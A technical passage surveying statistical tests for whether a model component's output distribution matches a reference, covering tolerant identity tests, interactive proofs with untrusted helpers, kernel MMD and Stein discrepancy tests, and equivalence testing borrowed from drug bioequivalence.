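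Comparing the observed frequencies with P also works as a tolerant test. With a threshold of 0.075, it takes about 400 million samples to distinguish a distance of 0.05 from one of 0.10. *New Statistical and Computational Results for Learning Junta Distributions* (2025) proves that a test of this kind takes on the order of (K + log(1/δ))/(ε2 − ε1)² samples. Lowering the error probability δ to 1 in 100,000 barely increases this number, since it adds only 11.5 to the numerator, where K is one million.

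The same theory gives the smallest gap between ε1 and ε2 that a test can resolve with a fixed number of samples. For K outcomes and N samples, *When Are Trade-Off Functions Testable from Finite Samples?* (2026) puts this gap at about K^(1/4)/√N without tolerance and √(K/N) with it, ignoring logarithmic factors. With a million outcomes and 100 million samples, these are about 0.003 and 0.1.

### Asking for closeness in a stricter distance

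A test can avoid needing the extra samples if it guarantees acceptance for fewer components, such as only those within a small chi-square distance of the reference model. This is a stricter condition than closeness in TV distance, because a small chi-square distance implies a small TV distance but not the reverse. In *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?*, Daskalakis, Kamath and Wright (2017) work out which distances can define the components to accept if the test must use few samples and still reject every component with a TV distance of at least ε.

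| The test must accept if | Reference known | Samples from both |
|---|---|---|
| chi-square distance ≤ ε²/4 | √K/ε² | K/log K |
| KL divergence ≤ ε²/4 | K/log K | K/log K |
| TV ≤ ε/2 | K/log K | K/log K |
| ℓ2 distance ≤ ε/√K | √K/ε² | same as for exact matches |

The KL divergence is Σ_y Q(y)·log(Q(y)/P(y)), and the ℓ2 distance is the square root of Σ_y (Q(y) − P(y))². The K/log K entries assume a fixed ε. The jump between the first two rows surprised the authors, because the chi-square distance and the KL divergence are nearly proportional for small errors.

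The user is still protected against false acceptance but has less assurance that a good component will pass. For ε = 0.1, the chi-square limit is 0.0025. A component qualifies if each of its probabilities is within 5% of the reference's, which keeps its TV distance below 0.025. The close component in the first table does not qualify. Its chi-square distance is 0.04, the same as the far component's, so no threshold on this distance can separate them.

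The chi-square distance weights errors on rare outcomes heavily. If a component moves probability 0.001 onto an outcome that has probability one in a million under P, the TV distance is only 0.001, but the chi-square distance is about 1, or 400 times the limit. If P gives an outcome zero probability and Q does not, the chi-square distance is infinite. This is a practical problem for neural networks that end in a softmax layer, because softmax gives every outcome some probability.

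This strictness is useful for some purposes. The weather component that made floods six times as likely as its reference did had a TV distance of only 0.01, but its chi-square distance is 0.056, well over the limit. Daskalakis and colleagues also strengthen the guarantee of rejection by requiring their test to reject whenever the Hellinger distance, √(½ Σ_y (√Q(y) − √P(y))²), is at least ε/√2. With ε = 0.1, the test must reject any component that gives a total probability of 0.01 to outcomes that P rules out.

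The chi-square method needs a reference with known probabilities. With a simulator as the reference, the only cheap option in the table is ℓ2 closeness, which is very demanding for a long list. For a million outcomes and ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.0001, so an error larger than that in a single probability is too much. (Kernel equivalence tests also measure closeness in a distance other than TV.)

### Getting help from someone the tester does not trust

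Tolerant testing is difficult because samples do not come with their probabilities. If the component truthfully reports Q(y) with each sample y, the number of samples needed no longer depends on K. The TV distance equals the average, over samples from Q, of max(0, 1 − P(y)/Q(y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. By a standard bound on averages, about 2,400 samples are enough to distinguish a distance of 0.05 from 0.10 with 5% error rates. Canonne and Rubinfeld (2014), in *Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data*, prove that on the order of 1/(ε2 − ε1)² samples are enough with this kind of access.

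But the party who reports the probabilities may be a developer who wants the component to pass. Chiesa and Gur (2017), in *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing*, show how a tester can use such a party's knowledge without trusting it. Applied to tolerant testing, their method has three steps:

1. The helper sends a table Q′ and claims that it lists the component's probabilities.
2. The tester computes the TV distance between Q′ and P, which takes no samples, and rejects if it exceeds ε1.
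3. The tester draws samples from the component and runs an ordinary identity test against Q′, with distance bound ε2 − ε1.

Suppose the component is 0.10 from P and the helper wants it to pass. To pass step 2, Q′ must be within 0.05 of P. By the triangle inequality, Q′ is then at least 0.05 from the component's real distribution, so the identity test will reject it with high probability. An honest helper passes both steps, even though it has to round the probabilities to keep the table finite, because a test with N samples can tolerate an error on the order of 1/N.

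For a million outcomes, step 3 takes on the order of √K/0.05² = 400,000 samples, compared with about 2 million without help. The reduction grows with K, reaching a factor of about 100 for a billion outcomes. The table for a million outcomes is a few megabytes, so it is easy to send. A developer who can read the probabilities from the network can produce the table easily, but anyone else would have to learn them from samples.

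When the list is longer, the messages need to be shorter. *Verifying The Unseen* (Herman and Rothblum, 2022) reduces the tester's samples and running time, and the communication, to about √K each, using two messages. The method covers only properties that do not depend on the names of the outcomes, such as distance from uniform, so it does not apply to every reference. In *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proofs for Distribution Properties*, an honest helper needs only about K samples and a similar amount of computing time, so it does not have to know the distribution in advance. But Couteau and colleagues cite a proof that when neither the tester nor the helper has enough samples to learn the distribution, no protocol for checking uniformity improves on testing alone.

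Even with a helper, a tester needs at least about √K samples to confirm a match with a uniform reference. Chiesa and Gur argue that because the tester has a description of P, it can compute how an honest helper would answer if Q equalled P, and so can run the whole protocol alone. A protocol with fewer samples would therefore give an identity test that violates Paninski's lower bound.

Recent work gets around this limit in two ways. The first gives the tester better access to the component. In *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles*, Biswas, Bun and colleagues (2025) let the tester make pairwise conditional queries, which make the component sample from only two named outcomes. Repeating a query gives an estimate of the ratio of the two probabilities. If the helper also sends a full table, the tester needs on the order of √(log K)/ε² queries, or about 1,500 for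 a million outcomes and a gap of 0.05, ignoring constant factors. For properties that don't depend on how the outcomes are named, they reduce the communication to about √K, while the number of queries grows only as a power of log K. Without a helper, some of these properties require at least K^(1/3) pairwise queries.

In the version with shorter messages, the helper states the approximate probability of each sampled outcome, and the tester checks the ratios. Checking ratios alone would miss a helper who multiplies every probability by the same factor. For example, if the component is uniform over 100 outcomes and the helper claims it is uniform over 10,000, every ratio is still 1. To catch this, Biswas and colleagues use a separate protocol that establishes the actual probability of selected outcomes, so the tester can compare the others with them.

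The other way around the limit is to have the helper prove that the two distributions are far apart instead. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2026) shows that a helper can prove that a distribution is far from uniform to a tester who draws only a constant number of samples. A classic guessing game shows how, and it works for any known reference. The tester secretly tosses a coin, draws an outcome from either Q or P accordingly, and asks the helper which one it came from. The best possible helper is right with probability ½ + ½·TV. This is 55% at a distance of 0.10 and 52.5% at 0.05, so telling the two apart with 5% error rates takes about 4,300 rounds, whatever the value of K.

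So a critic can prove that a component is bad with fewer samples, while a developer who wants to prove that it is good still needs the tester to draw about √K. A component does not pass just because nobody wins the game, since a helper may play badly or not know Q well enough.

The tester's messages and verdict can leak information about its samples, and *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026) gives protocols that limit this leakage. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) consider a tester that must choose the better of two models with the help of two competing helpers, at least one of them honest. The helpers evaluate the models and the ground truth. If they report different values, the tester checks one disputed value itself and trusts the helper who was right, so it needs only one query to the models or the ground truth. However, the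 ground truth is a fixed answer for each input, so the result does not directly cover a reference whose outputs are random.

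## Kernel tests for a component with continuous outputs

Suppose the component now predicts tomorrow's temperature instead of naming the weather. Two samples almost never have exactly the same temperature, so the user has no repeats to count. Any finite set of temperatures has probability zero under a continuous reference P, so the TV distance between the observed frequencies and P is always 1. The user could round the outputs into bins and use a test for a finite list, but the test would miss any mismatch within a bin, and with ten bins per coordinate, an output with ten coordinates would need ten billion bins. Kernel tests avoid bins by scoring how similar two outputs are.

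### The largest difference in means

The TV distance equals the largest shift in the mean of any score between 0 and 1. For continuous outputs, this family of scores is too large to estimate from samples. Some score always equals 1 on every output drawn from Q and 0 on every output drawn from P, so the observed shift is 1 even if the component is perfect. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) limits the search to a family F of smooth functions:

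MMD(P, Q) = max over f in F of (mean of f under P − mean of f under Q).

The family F comes from a kernel k(y, y′), which measures the similarity of two outputs. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel exp(−|y − y′|²/(2σ²)), which equals 1 for identical outputs and is nearly 0 for outputs more than a few multiples of the width σ apart. F contains the weighted sums f(t) = Σ_i a_i k(z_i, t) whose squared size Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j k(z_i, z_j) is at most 1, and the limits of such sums. A function that swings up and down over a short distance needs large weights of opposite sign, so the bound on size keeps the functions smooth.

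Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, solve this maximization exactly. Let w(t) be the average similarity of t to outputs of P, minus its average similarity to outputs of Q. The difference in means of any f is then the inner product of f and w. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is largest when f is proportional to w, and the maximum equals the size of w. Writing p and p′ for independent outputs of P, and q and q′ for independent outputs of Q, the squared size is

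MMD² = E k(p, p′) + E k(q, q′) − 2·E k(p, q).

If the distributions differ, outputs from the same source are on average more alike than outputs from different sources. To estimate MMD², the user replaces each expectation with an average over pairs of samples. Leaving out the comparison of each sample with itself makes the estimate unbiased.

Suppose the reference returns 0, 1 and 2, the component returns 3, 4 and 5, and σ = 1. The kernel is 0.607 at distance 1, 0.135 at distance 2, 0.011 at distance 3 and below 0.001 at distances 4 and 5.

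| Pairs | Distances | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Within the reference's sample | 1, 1, 2 | 0.449 |
| Within the component's sample | 1, 1, 2 | 0.449 |
| Between the samples | 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 | 0.101 |

The estimate is 0.449 + 0.449 − 2 × 0.101 = 0.696. If the reference had returned 0, 2 and 4 and the component had returned 1, 3 and 5, the estimate would be −0.501. The true MMD² cannot be negative, but an unbiased estimate of a number near zero must sometimes be negative.

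### A threshold from shuffling

The user can judge whether 0.696 is large by recomputing the estimate for every way of splitting the six points into two groups of three. There are 20 splits, and their estimates average exactly zero. The largest estimate is 0.696, which occurs twice because swapping the two groups doesn't change the estimate, and the next largest is 0.284. If Q = P, the labels "reference" and "component" are arbitrary and every split is equally likely, so the observed split has a 10% chance of being one of the two with the largest estimate. The test therefore cannot reject Q = P at the 5% level with three samples from each source. It can with four from each, because there are then 70 splits and 2/70 is 2.9%.

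Larger samples have too many splits to list, so the user draws some at random. Chatalic, Letizia and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Nyström-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations*, use 199 shuffles:

1. Compute the statistic for the original samples.
2. Pool the samples, shuffle them, split them into groups of the original sizes and recompute the statistic, 199 times.
3. Reject if the original value is among the ten largest of the 200, breaking ties at random.

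This procedure provably has a false-alarm rate of exactly 5% for any sample size, as long as the samples are independent. Gretton and colleagues give a threshold that needs no resampling, but it is very conservative. With 1,000 samples from each source, the test rejects only if the estimated MMD exceeds 0.154, although noise alone typically produces at most about 0.045.

The shuffling test is still an ordinary test of P = Q, so passing it does not certify the component.

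### An error that does not depend on dimension

The estimated MMD is more informative than the test's pass/fail result. Gretton and colleagues bound the error of the version that includes self-comparisons. If the kernel lies between 0 and 1 and the user draws N samples from each source, this estimate is within 4/√N + t of the true MMD with probability at least 1 − 2·exp(−Nt²/4). At 95% confidence, the error bound is about 7.8/√N, which is 0.078 for 10,000 samples and 0.008 for a million. The bound does not depend on the number of coordinates, so it is the same for a single temperature and for an image with a million pixels.

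This gives the user an upper limit on the MMD, which is the basis of kernel equivalence tests. The limit also bounds changes in average loss. If a smooth loss function belongs to F after division by some number B, its mean shifts by at most B times the MMD when Q replaces P. This bound does not cover the probability of an event when the kernel is Gaussian, because that probability is the average of a function that jumps from 0 to 1, and no such function is a multiple of one in F.

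### A small MMD does not imply a small TV distance

When the kernel is at most 1, every function in F lies between −1 and 1, so the MMD is at most twice the TV distance. A large estimated MMD is therefore evidence of a large TV distance, as *Which Spaces can be Embedded in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces?* (2023) points out. If the data show that the MMD exceeds 0.2, the TV distance exceeds 0.1, and the user can reject the component if the distance bound is 0.1.

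A small MMD does not guarantee a small TV distance. Suppose we draw two lists of 10,000 temperatures from P and build two components, each of which returns a random entry from its own list. The lists have no entry in common, so the TV distance between the components is 1, but their MMD is typically no more than 0.014.

A kernel is characteristic if its MMD is zero only when the two distributions are equal. *Strictly proper kernel scores and characteristic kernels on compact spaces* (2017) proves that, for every characteristic kernel on an infinite set of possible outputs, some pairs of distributions have a TV distance of 1 and an MMD as small as we like. More generally, for any distribution P and any distance δ up to 1, there are two distributions within TV distance δ of P and exactly δ from each other whose MMD is as small as we like.

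These pairs don't have to be lists of isolated points. Suppose the component predicts wind direction, written as a fraction y of a full turn, and all directions are equally likely under P. Let Q have density 1 + sin(2πmy), which has m crests around the compass. For every whole number m, the TV distance is

½ ∫ |sin(2πmy)| dy = 1/π ≈ 0.318.

The MMD depends heavily on m. With a Gaussian kernel wrapped around the circle,

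MMD² = σ·√(π/2)·exp(−2π²σ²m²).

The exponential comes from the kernel's Fourier spectrum, which gives the strength of each wave that makes up the kernel. A Gaussian contains very little of the high-frequency waves, so for σ = 0.1 the exponential falls from 0.82 at m = 1 to about 3 × 10⁻⁹ at m = 10. *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures* (Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues, 2009) proves more generally that distributions can have a very small MMD when they differ only at high frequencies.

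The table shows how many samples from each source are needed for MMD² to reach three times the standard deviation its estimate would have if P = Q.

| Crests m | TV | MMD², σ = 0.1 | Samples | MMD², σ = 0.01 | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.318 | 0.103 | 28 | 0.0125 | 89 |
| 3 | 0.318 | 0.021 | 135 | 0.0123 | 90 |
| 5 | 0.318 | 0.0009 | 3,200 | 0.0119 | 93 |
| 10 | 0.318 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9 billion | 0.0103 | 108 |

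As Gretton and colleagues describe, the MMD with a Gaussian kernel is, up to a constant, the square root of the integrated squared difference between the two densities after blurring. This explains the numbers above, because a blur about a tenth of a turn wide leaves a single crest almost unchanged but averages ten crests into a flat line. A user who suspects the ten crests could still detect them with about 20 samples, because the directions with above-average density have a total probability of 0.82 under Q and 0.50 under P.

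The exponential decay is exact only on a circle. If y runs along a line from 0 to 1, the wave starts and stops abruptly, and the blur does not cancel it completely near the ends. At m = 10 the squared MMD is then about 5 × 10⁻⁴, so the user would need roughly 5,000 samples instead of 9 billion, which is still almost 200 times as many as for one crest. For larger m, the squared MMD falls like 1/m².

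A fixed limit on MMD also allows larger shifts as the number of coordinates grows. Shifting a standard normal distribution by one standard deviation along one coordinate gives a TV distance of 0.38 in any dimension. If the kernel's width is about the typical distance between samples, the squared MMD of this shift is 0.028 with 10 coordinates and 0.003 with 100.

### Choosing the kernel width

Each kernel width works best for mismatches of a certain size. The narrow kernel in the table needs about three times as many samples as the wide one to detect a mismatch with a single crest, but far fewer when there are ten crests. At 100 crests, even the narrow kernel would need about 30 billion samples.

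Most users set the width to the median distance between points in the pooled sample. Shuffling leaves the pooled sample unchanged, so this choice preserves the exact false-alarm rate. However, *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2023) reports that it performs poorly when the distributions differ at a scale far from the median distance. For uniform wind directions, the median distance is a quarter of a turn. With that width, detecting even three crests by the criterion in the table takes about 460,000 samples.

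Another option is to use part of the data to choose the width that works best and run the test on the rest, which leaves fewer samples for testing. Trying several widths on the same data and reporting the most favorable result raises the false-alarm rate, unless the user repeats the whole selection in every shuffle.

Chatterjee and Bhattacharya combine several kernels in one test. They compute an MMD² estimate for each kernel and merge the estimates with weights that account for their variances and correlations. The test can detect both broad and fine differences, and in their simulations it had more power than tests with a single kernel. The gain depends on which kernels are combined. Chatterjee and Ramdas (2025), in *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test*, tried such combinations on ten-dimensional normal distributions whose covariances differed by a factor of 1.3. Combining three widths,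 at one, two and four times the median, could raise power significantly, but combining a Gaussian and a Laplace kernel that both used the median width did not.

### The limit for every test

No statistic can detect every mismatch of a given TV distance, as Paninski's tilted components show. We divide the interval from 0 to 1 into K equal cells and tilt each pair of cells at random as before, to densities 1 + 2ε and 1 − 2ε, so the TV distance from uniform is again ε. A sample's position inside its cell doesn't help detect the tilt, so the user faces the same problem as with a list of K outcomes and needs at least about √K/ε² samples. Unlike with a finite list, K can be as large as we like here, so no number of samples is enough for every K. With ε = 0.25, a million samples and about six trillion cells, the false-alarm and miss rates of any test add up to at least 95%. Le Cam established limits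 of this kind, as did Barron in a 1989 paper on goodness-of-fit tests.

In an example from Gretton and colleagues, a component stores a list of N² outputs of P and returns entries at random. In N draws, no entry is drawn twice about 61% of the time, and the draws are then distributed exactly like N fresh samples from P. A longer list brings this chance as close to 1 as we like.

A generator that turns a 32-bit random seed into an output can return at most about 4.3 billion different values, so its total variation (TV) distance from any continuous reference is 1. Few users would reject it for that reason. This suggests that a TV bound on continuous outputs is useful only if the smallest difference that matters is also stated.

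One way to make that statement is to assume that the densities are smooth. Suppose the output has d coordinates, each between 0 and 1, and neither density changes faster than a fixed rate. The densities are then nearly constant in a cell whose side is a small multiple of ε, so comparing cell probabilities misses little of the mismatch. The number of cells K is proportional to (1/ε)^d, so the sample complexity √K/ε² grows like (1/ε)^(2 + d/2). If the densities have s bounded derivatives, the exponent is 2 + d/(2s). Ingster developed the theory behind these rates in the 1980s and 1990s. For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the sample complexities are as follows.

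| Coordinates d | One derivative | Two derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | 180 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 10 million | 32,000 |
| 20 | 1 trillion | 10 million |

Chatalic and colleagues cite proofs that carefully tuned MMD tests achieve the best possible rates in certain smooth settings. The tuning includes narrowing the kernel as the sample grows, so that the test can detect finer differences.

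The table shows that the difficulty of learning about TV depends on dimension. This is consistent with the dimension-free error of the MMD, which applies only to estimating the MMD itself.

The user cannot confirm from samples that a network's output density is smooth, because the tilted components would also pass that check, but can make it smooth by adding a little random noise to every output. Adding the same kind of noise to both the component and the reference cannot increase the TV distance between them. The certificate then covers the noisy component compared with the noisy reference, and the noise level determines how fine a difference counts.

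A test can also target TV more directly. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (Ribero, Schrab and Gretton, 2026) uses half of a split sample to estimate the ratio of the two densities. For TV, it then compares how often fresh samples from each source fall in the region where the estimated ratio is at least 1. The true difference between the two sources' probabilities of falling in that region cannot exceed the TV distance, so the result estimates a lower bound on TV even if the ratio is badly wrong. Classifier tests in particle physics rely on the same principle.

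Their test has guaranteed power once the TV distance exceeds a constant times N^(−1/6), under the strongest smoothness assumption they consider. Detecting a distance of 0.1 then requires about a million samples, multiplied by an unknown constant. Under a weaker assumption, halfway down their range, the exponent is −1/10, and the same distance requires about ten billion samples, again multiplied by an unknown constant. In their experiments, no single measure of distance gave the best test in every case, but at least one usually did well, so they also provide a test that combines several measures.

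### Cheaper kernel tests

The basic MMD estimate compares every pair of samples. A pooled sample of 40,000, the size of one physics experiment in Chatalic and colleagues' paper, has 800 million pairs. Their test picks a small set of landmark points from the pooled sample, describes every output by its similarity to the landmarks, and compares the two groups' average descriptions. With √40,000 = 200 landmarks, this takes 8 million kernel evaluations, a hundredth as many. Shuffling takes little computation because it changes only the group labels, so the test can reuse the descriptions.

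The approximation loses little power. No test can reliably detect an MMD much smaller than 1/√N, and Chatalic and colleagues prove that their approximate test reaches this limit, up to a constant, if it has enough landmarks. The number required depends on how quickly the kernel's spectrum decays. On samples small enough for the exact test, the two tests had similar power. In 1,000 trials where both samples came from the same three-dimensional normal distribution, the approximate test gave false alarms 4.4% of the time at a nominal level of 5%.

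Other experiments used simulated collisions in which Q was the background process with a small share of a new signal mixed in. The share was 20% in a dataset with 14 features and 5% in a dataset with 8, so the TV distances were at most 0.20 and 0.05. On both datasets, the landmark test had as much power as a leading fast method based on random waves and more power than a method that compresses the samples first.

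Chatterjee and Ramdas remove the shuffling instead. Their test processes the samples in order and compares each new pair, one output from each source, with the average of the pairs before it. If P = Q, the sum of these comparisons, divided by an estimate of its standard deviation, approaches a standard normal distribution. The user can reject P = Q at the 5% level when this ratio exceeds 1.645, without computing 200 shuffled values. In simulations with 200 samples and between 10 and 500 coordinates, the normal approximation was close.

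When the distributions differ, the statistic's variance in large samples is 5/4 that of the usual estimate, so it needs about 25% more data for the same precision. The test had slightly less power than the full test with 200 shuffles. It still compares every pair, and its false-alarm rate is guaranteed only in the limit of many samples. The theory also requires choosing the kernel width without looking at the data, although using the median worked in the experiments.

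### A reference with a known density

All of these tests need samples from P. Some references are instead given as a formula, often with an unknown constant. In a physical model, for example, P(y) may be proportional to exp(−energy(y)), and finding the constant would require integrating over every possible output. In *A Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Goodness-of-fit Tests*, Liu, Lee and Jordan (2016) test a component against such a reference without drawing samples from the reference.

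Their method uses the gradient of the log density, s_P(y) = ∇ log P(y). The unknown constant adds a fixed number to log P, so it drops out of the gradient. For a single coordinate and any smooth function f that does not grow too fast,

E[s_P(y)·f(y) + f′(y)] = 0 when y comes from P.

This holds because P(y) times the bracket is the derivative of P(y)·f(y), which integrates to zero. For a standard normal reference, s_P(y) = −y. Taking f(y) = 1 then implies that the mean is 0, and taking f(y) = y implies that the mean of y² is 1. If y comes from Q instead, the expectation equals the average under Q of (s_P(y) − s_Q(y))·f(y), which is generally not zero.

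The kernel Stein discrepancy (KSD) is the largest value of this expectation over the family F. As with the MMD, its square has a closed form as an average over pairs of outputs, but here both outputs come from Q. For one coordinate, each pair contributes

s_P(y)·s_P(y′)·k + s_P(y)·∂k/∂y′ + s_P(y′)·∂k/∂y + ∂²k/∂y∂y′,

where k stands for k(y, y′). The user averages this over all pairs of different samples. To set a threshold, Liu and colleagues recompute the average many times with random weights on the samples, which gives the correct false-alarm rate in the limit of many samples. Under mild conditions on the densities and the kernel, the KSD is zero only if Q = P.

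The KSD can fail to detect a missing peak because it relies on gradients. Near a peak of P, the gradient of log P describes the peak's shape but not how much probability it holds. Suppose P is an equal mixture of two normal distributions with standard deviation 1, centered at −5 and 5, and the component's output distribution Q has only the peak at 5. The TV distance is almost exactly 0.5, but the gradients of log P and log Q differ noticeably only near zero and below, where Q almost never produces a sample. For any kernel with values of at most 1, the squared KSD is below 3 × 10⁻¹¹. The random error in estimating it shrinks like 1/N, so the user would need many billions of samples to detect that half of the distribution is missing.

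A two-sample test with a kernel of ordinary width would detect this from a few dozen samples, if the user could draw them from P. Otherwise, the user can count how many of the component's outputs fall near each peak and compare the counts with the peaks' weights under P, which is an identity test on a short list. But to get those weights from the formula, the user has to integrate the density over each peak, which is the kind of calculation the KSD was meant to avoid.

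## Kernel tests that can conclude two distributions are close

A kernel test of P = Q cannot certify a component by failing to reject, because a test with too few samples can miss a real difference. Drug regulators had the same problem with generics. A manufacturer must show that a generic puts nearly the same amount of the active substance into the blood as the original. For years the usual evidence was a test that found no significant difference and had an estimated power of 0.80. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) compares this practice with the procedure regulators now use, in which the manufacturer has to prove similarity.

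### Two one-sided tests

*Statistical and regulatory considerations in assessments of interchangeability of biological drug products* describes a typical study in which 18 to 60 healthy volunteers take both products at different times and researchers compare the drug concentrations in their blood. *Safety and Pharmacokinetic Assessment of Oral Proglumide in Those with Hepatic Impairment* follows US guidelines, which usually require the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two averages to lie between 80% and 125%, or between −0.223 and 0.223 on a natural log scale.

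Suppose a study of 24 volunteers finds a log ratio of 0.05, so the generic's average is about 5% higher, with a standard error of 0.06. The analyst runs two tests, each at the 5% level:

1. The null hypothesis is that the true ratio is 80% or less. The estimate is (0.05 + 0.223)/0.06 = 4.6 standard errors above that limit, and rejection requires 1.72.
2. The null hypothesis is that the true ratio is 125% or more. The estimate is (0.223 − 0.05)/0.06 = 2.9 standard errors below that limit, which is also enough.

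Rejecting both null hypotheses establishes equivalence. The overall false acceptance rate is still at most 5%. This is because the true ratio cannot be both below 80% and above 125%, so a false acceptance always requires wrongly rejecting the one null hypothesis that is true. The procedure gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% interval lies inside the limits.

The next table keeps the estimate at 0.05 and changes only the precision of the study.

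| Standard error | 90% interval for the ratio | Two one-sided tests | Test of no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.02 to 1.09 | equivalent | significant difference |
| 0.06 | 0.95 to 1.17 | equivalent | no significant difference |
| 0.12 | 0.86 to 1.29 | equivalence not shown | no significant difference |

The test of no difference favors the least precise study over the most precise one, and the equivalence procedure does the opposite. If the standard error exceeds 0.13, even an estimated ratio of exactly 1 cannot establish equivalence.

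These tests compare only averages. *Assessing individual equivalence in parallel group and crossover designs* points out that equal averages do not guarantee equal variability or similar distributions. A component that predicts the right average temperature but twice the right spread would pass.

### Reversing the null hypothesis for whole distributions

In *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, Liu and Gandy (2026) apply the same idea to entire distributions. They measure the discrepancy D between Q and P with either the MMD, which needs samples from both, or the kernel Stein discrepancy (KSD), which needs samples from Q and the gradient of P's log density. The user chooses a margin θ, and the null hypothesis is that D is at least θ.

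| Test | Null hypothesis | Error that the significance level limits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Q = P | rejecting a perfect component |
| Robust | D ≤ θ | rejecting a component within the margin |
| Equivalence | D ≥ θ | accepting a component outside the margin |

A robust test protects the developer from having a good model rejected because of a few outliers. Liu and Briol (2024) designed one in *On the Robustness of Kernel Goodness-of-Fit Tests*. A single extreme outlier can make the usual KSD estimate arbitrarily large, because the gradient of the log density often grows without limit far from the center. Their test caps the influence of each sample by giving distant outputs less weight, and it rejects only if the estimate exceeds θ by more than sampling error would explain. With 500 samples in 50 dimensions and an allowance for 10% contamination, the test rejected at most 5% of the time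 when contamination was within the allowance, and nearly always when it was well above.

Passing a robust test, like passing an ordinary one, is not evidence that the two distributions are close. To guard against both errors, a user can run a robust test with a small margin and an equivalence test with a larger one, much as a tolerant test uses two distances.

### The normal test

The simpler equivalence test treats the estimate of D² as normally distributed:

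1. Estimate D² from the samples.
2. Estimate the standard deviation s of that estimate, from how much the individual samples' contributions vary.
3. Accept the component if the estimate plus 1.645·s is below θ².

In *Testing semiparametric model-equivalence hypotheses based on the characteristic function*, Chen, Meintanis and Zhu (2021) developed this test for two samples of equal size, using a distance that is in effect the squared MMD. Liu and Gandy extend it to samples of unequal size and to the KSD.

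The test no longer controls the rate of false acceptance when the margin θ is small. The error in the estimate has a nearly normal part, proportional to D/√N, and a skewed part of about 1/N that remains even when D is zero. The normal approximation therefore works only if D is well above 1/√N. The hardest components to reject have D equal to θ, so the approximation is poor for them when θ is small. The usual estimate of s can also be too low.

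Chen and colleagues show the effect in simulations. Their reference model returned six independent standard normal numbers, and the component added the same shift to each. They set the margin at the discrepancy for a shift of 2.0, so a test is correct to accept a shift of 1.7 but wrong to accept 2.0. The kernel was exp(−|y − y′|^γ), and each rate comes from 2,000 trials at a nominal level of 5%.

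| γ | Samples from each source | Accepted at shift 2.0 | Accepted at shift 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 5.0% | 97.9% |
| 0.5 | 300 | 4.2% | 100% |
| 2 | 100 | 10.4% | 13.9% |
| 2 | 300 | 5.9% | 10.9% |

With γ = 2, the kernel is a narrow Gaussian that gives nearly every pair of six-dimensional outputs a similarity close to zero. The squared MMD is 0.0159 at a shift of 2.0 and 0.0155 at 1.7, so the test can hardly distinguish the two shifts. The margin on the unsquared MMD is 0.126, barely above 1/√N = 0.1 for 100 samples, and the test accepts bad components at twice the intended rate.

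### The bootstrap test

Liu and Gandy avoid the normal approximation by using the triangle inequality. Write Q_N and P_N for the distributions that give equal weight to each of the N samples from Q and from P. Then

MMD(Q, P) ≤ MMD(Q, Q_N) + MMD(Q_N, P_N) + MMD(P_N, P).

The user can compute the middle term. The other two are sampling errors, which the user cannot observe but can imitate by resampling:

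1. Draw N outputs, with replacement, from the component's N samples, and compute the MMD between this resample and the original sample.
2. Do the same for the reference's samples and add the two results.
3. Repeat many times and let η be the value that 95% of these sums do not exceed.
4. Accept the component if the observed MMD plus η is below θ.

If the true MMD is θ or more, the component can pass only if the two sampling errors add up to more than η, which happens at most about 5% of the time. The KSD version has only one sampling error, because P is known exactly.

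Using the triangle inequality lowers the test's power because the bound allows for the worst case, in which both sampling errors make the samples look closer than the distributions are. Most sampling errors point in other directions and hardly change the distance, so the actual rate of false acceptance at the margin is often well below 5%, and good components fail more often than they need to.

The guarantee also holds only in the limit of many samples, and separately for each pair of distributions, so at a fixed N some components outside the margin might pass more than 5% of the time. The error bound from Gretton and colleagues, about 7.8/√N for a kernel between 0 and 1, holds at every N and for every pair of distributions. Under this bound, a user can accept a component only if the observed MMD plus 7.8/√N is below θ. For 10,000 samples this adds 0.078 to the observed MMD, while η would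 be at most about 0.03.

### What the experiments found

Liu and Gandy ran each experiment 100 times at the 5% level. In the simplest, the component and the reference were normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and slightly different means. With 200 samples, they set the KSD margin to match mean differences of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, which correspond to TV distances of 0.04, 0.08, 0.12 and 0.24. The normal test had more power at every margin but accepted too many components close to the margin, especially when the margin was small. The bootstrap test controlled the false acceptance rate. With only 100 repetitions, a true rate of 5% can easily produce an observed rate anywhere from 1% to 10%, so the experiment can reveal a large failure but not confirm the exact rate.

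Another experiment used a restricted Boltzmann machine with 50 observed variables, an energy-based model whose normalizing constant is hard to compute. The component was the same model with noise added to some parameters. With 500 samples and a margin chosen to give 80% power, the bootstrap test accepted a perfect component slightly more than 80% of the time, the normal test always accepted it, and neither test accepted bad components too often.

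For 784-pixel images, the reference was a set of handwritten 1s, and the component replaced some of them with 3s. The normal test again accepted too many components outside the margin, but the bootstrap test did not, and it accepted a perfect component almost every time.

### Choosing the margin

Liu and Gandy suggest choosing θ from the data, as the smallest margin at which the test has a given power. For the KSD, let γ₉₅ and γ₈₀ be the values that the sampling error stays below 95% and 80% of the time. To accept components within θ′ of the reference with probability at least 80%, the user sets

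θ = θ′ + γ₉₅ + γ₈₀.

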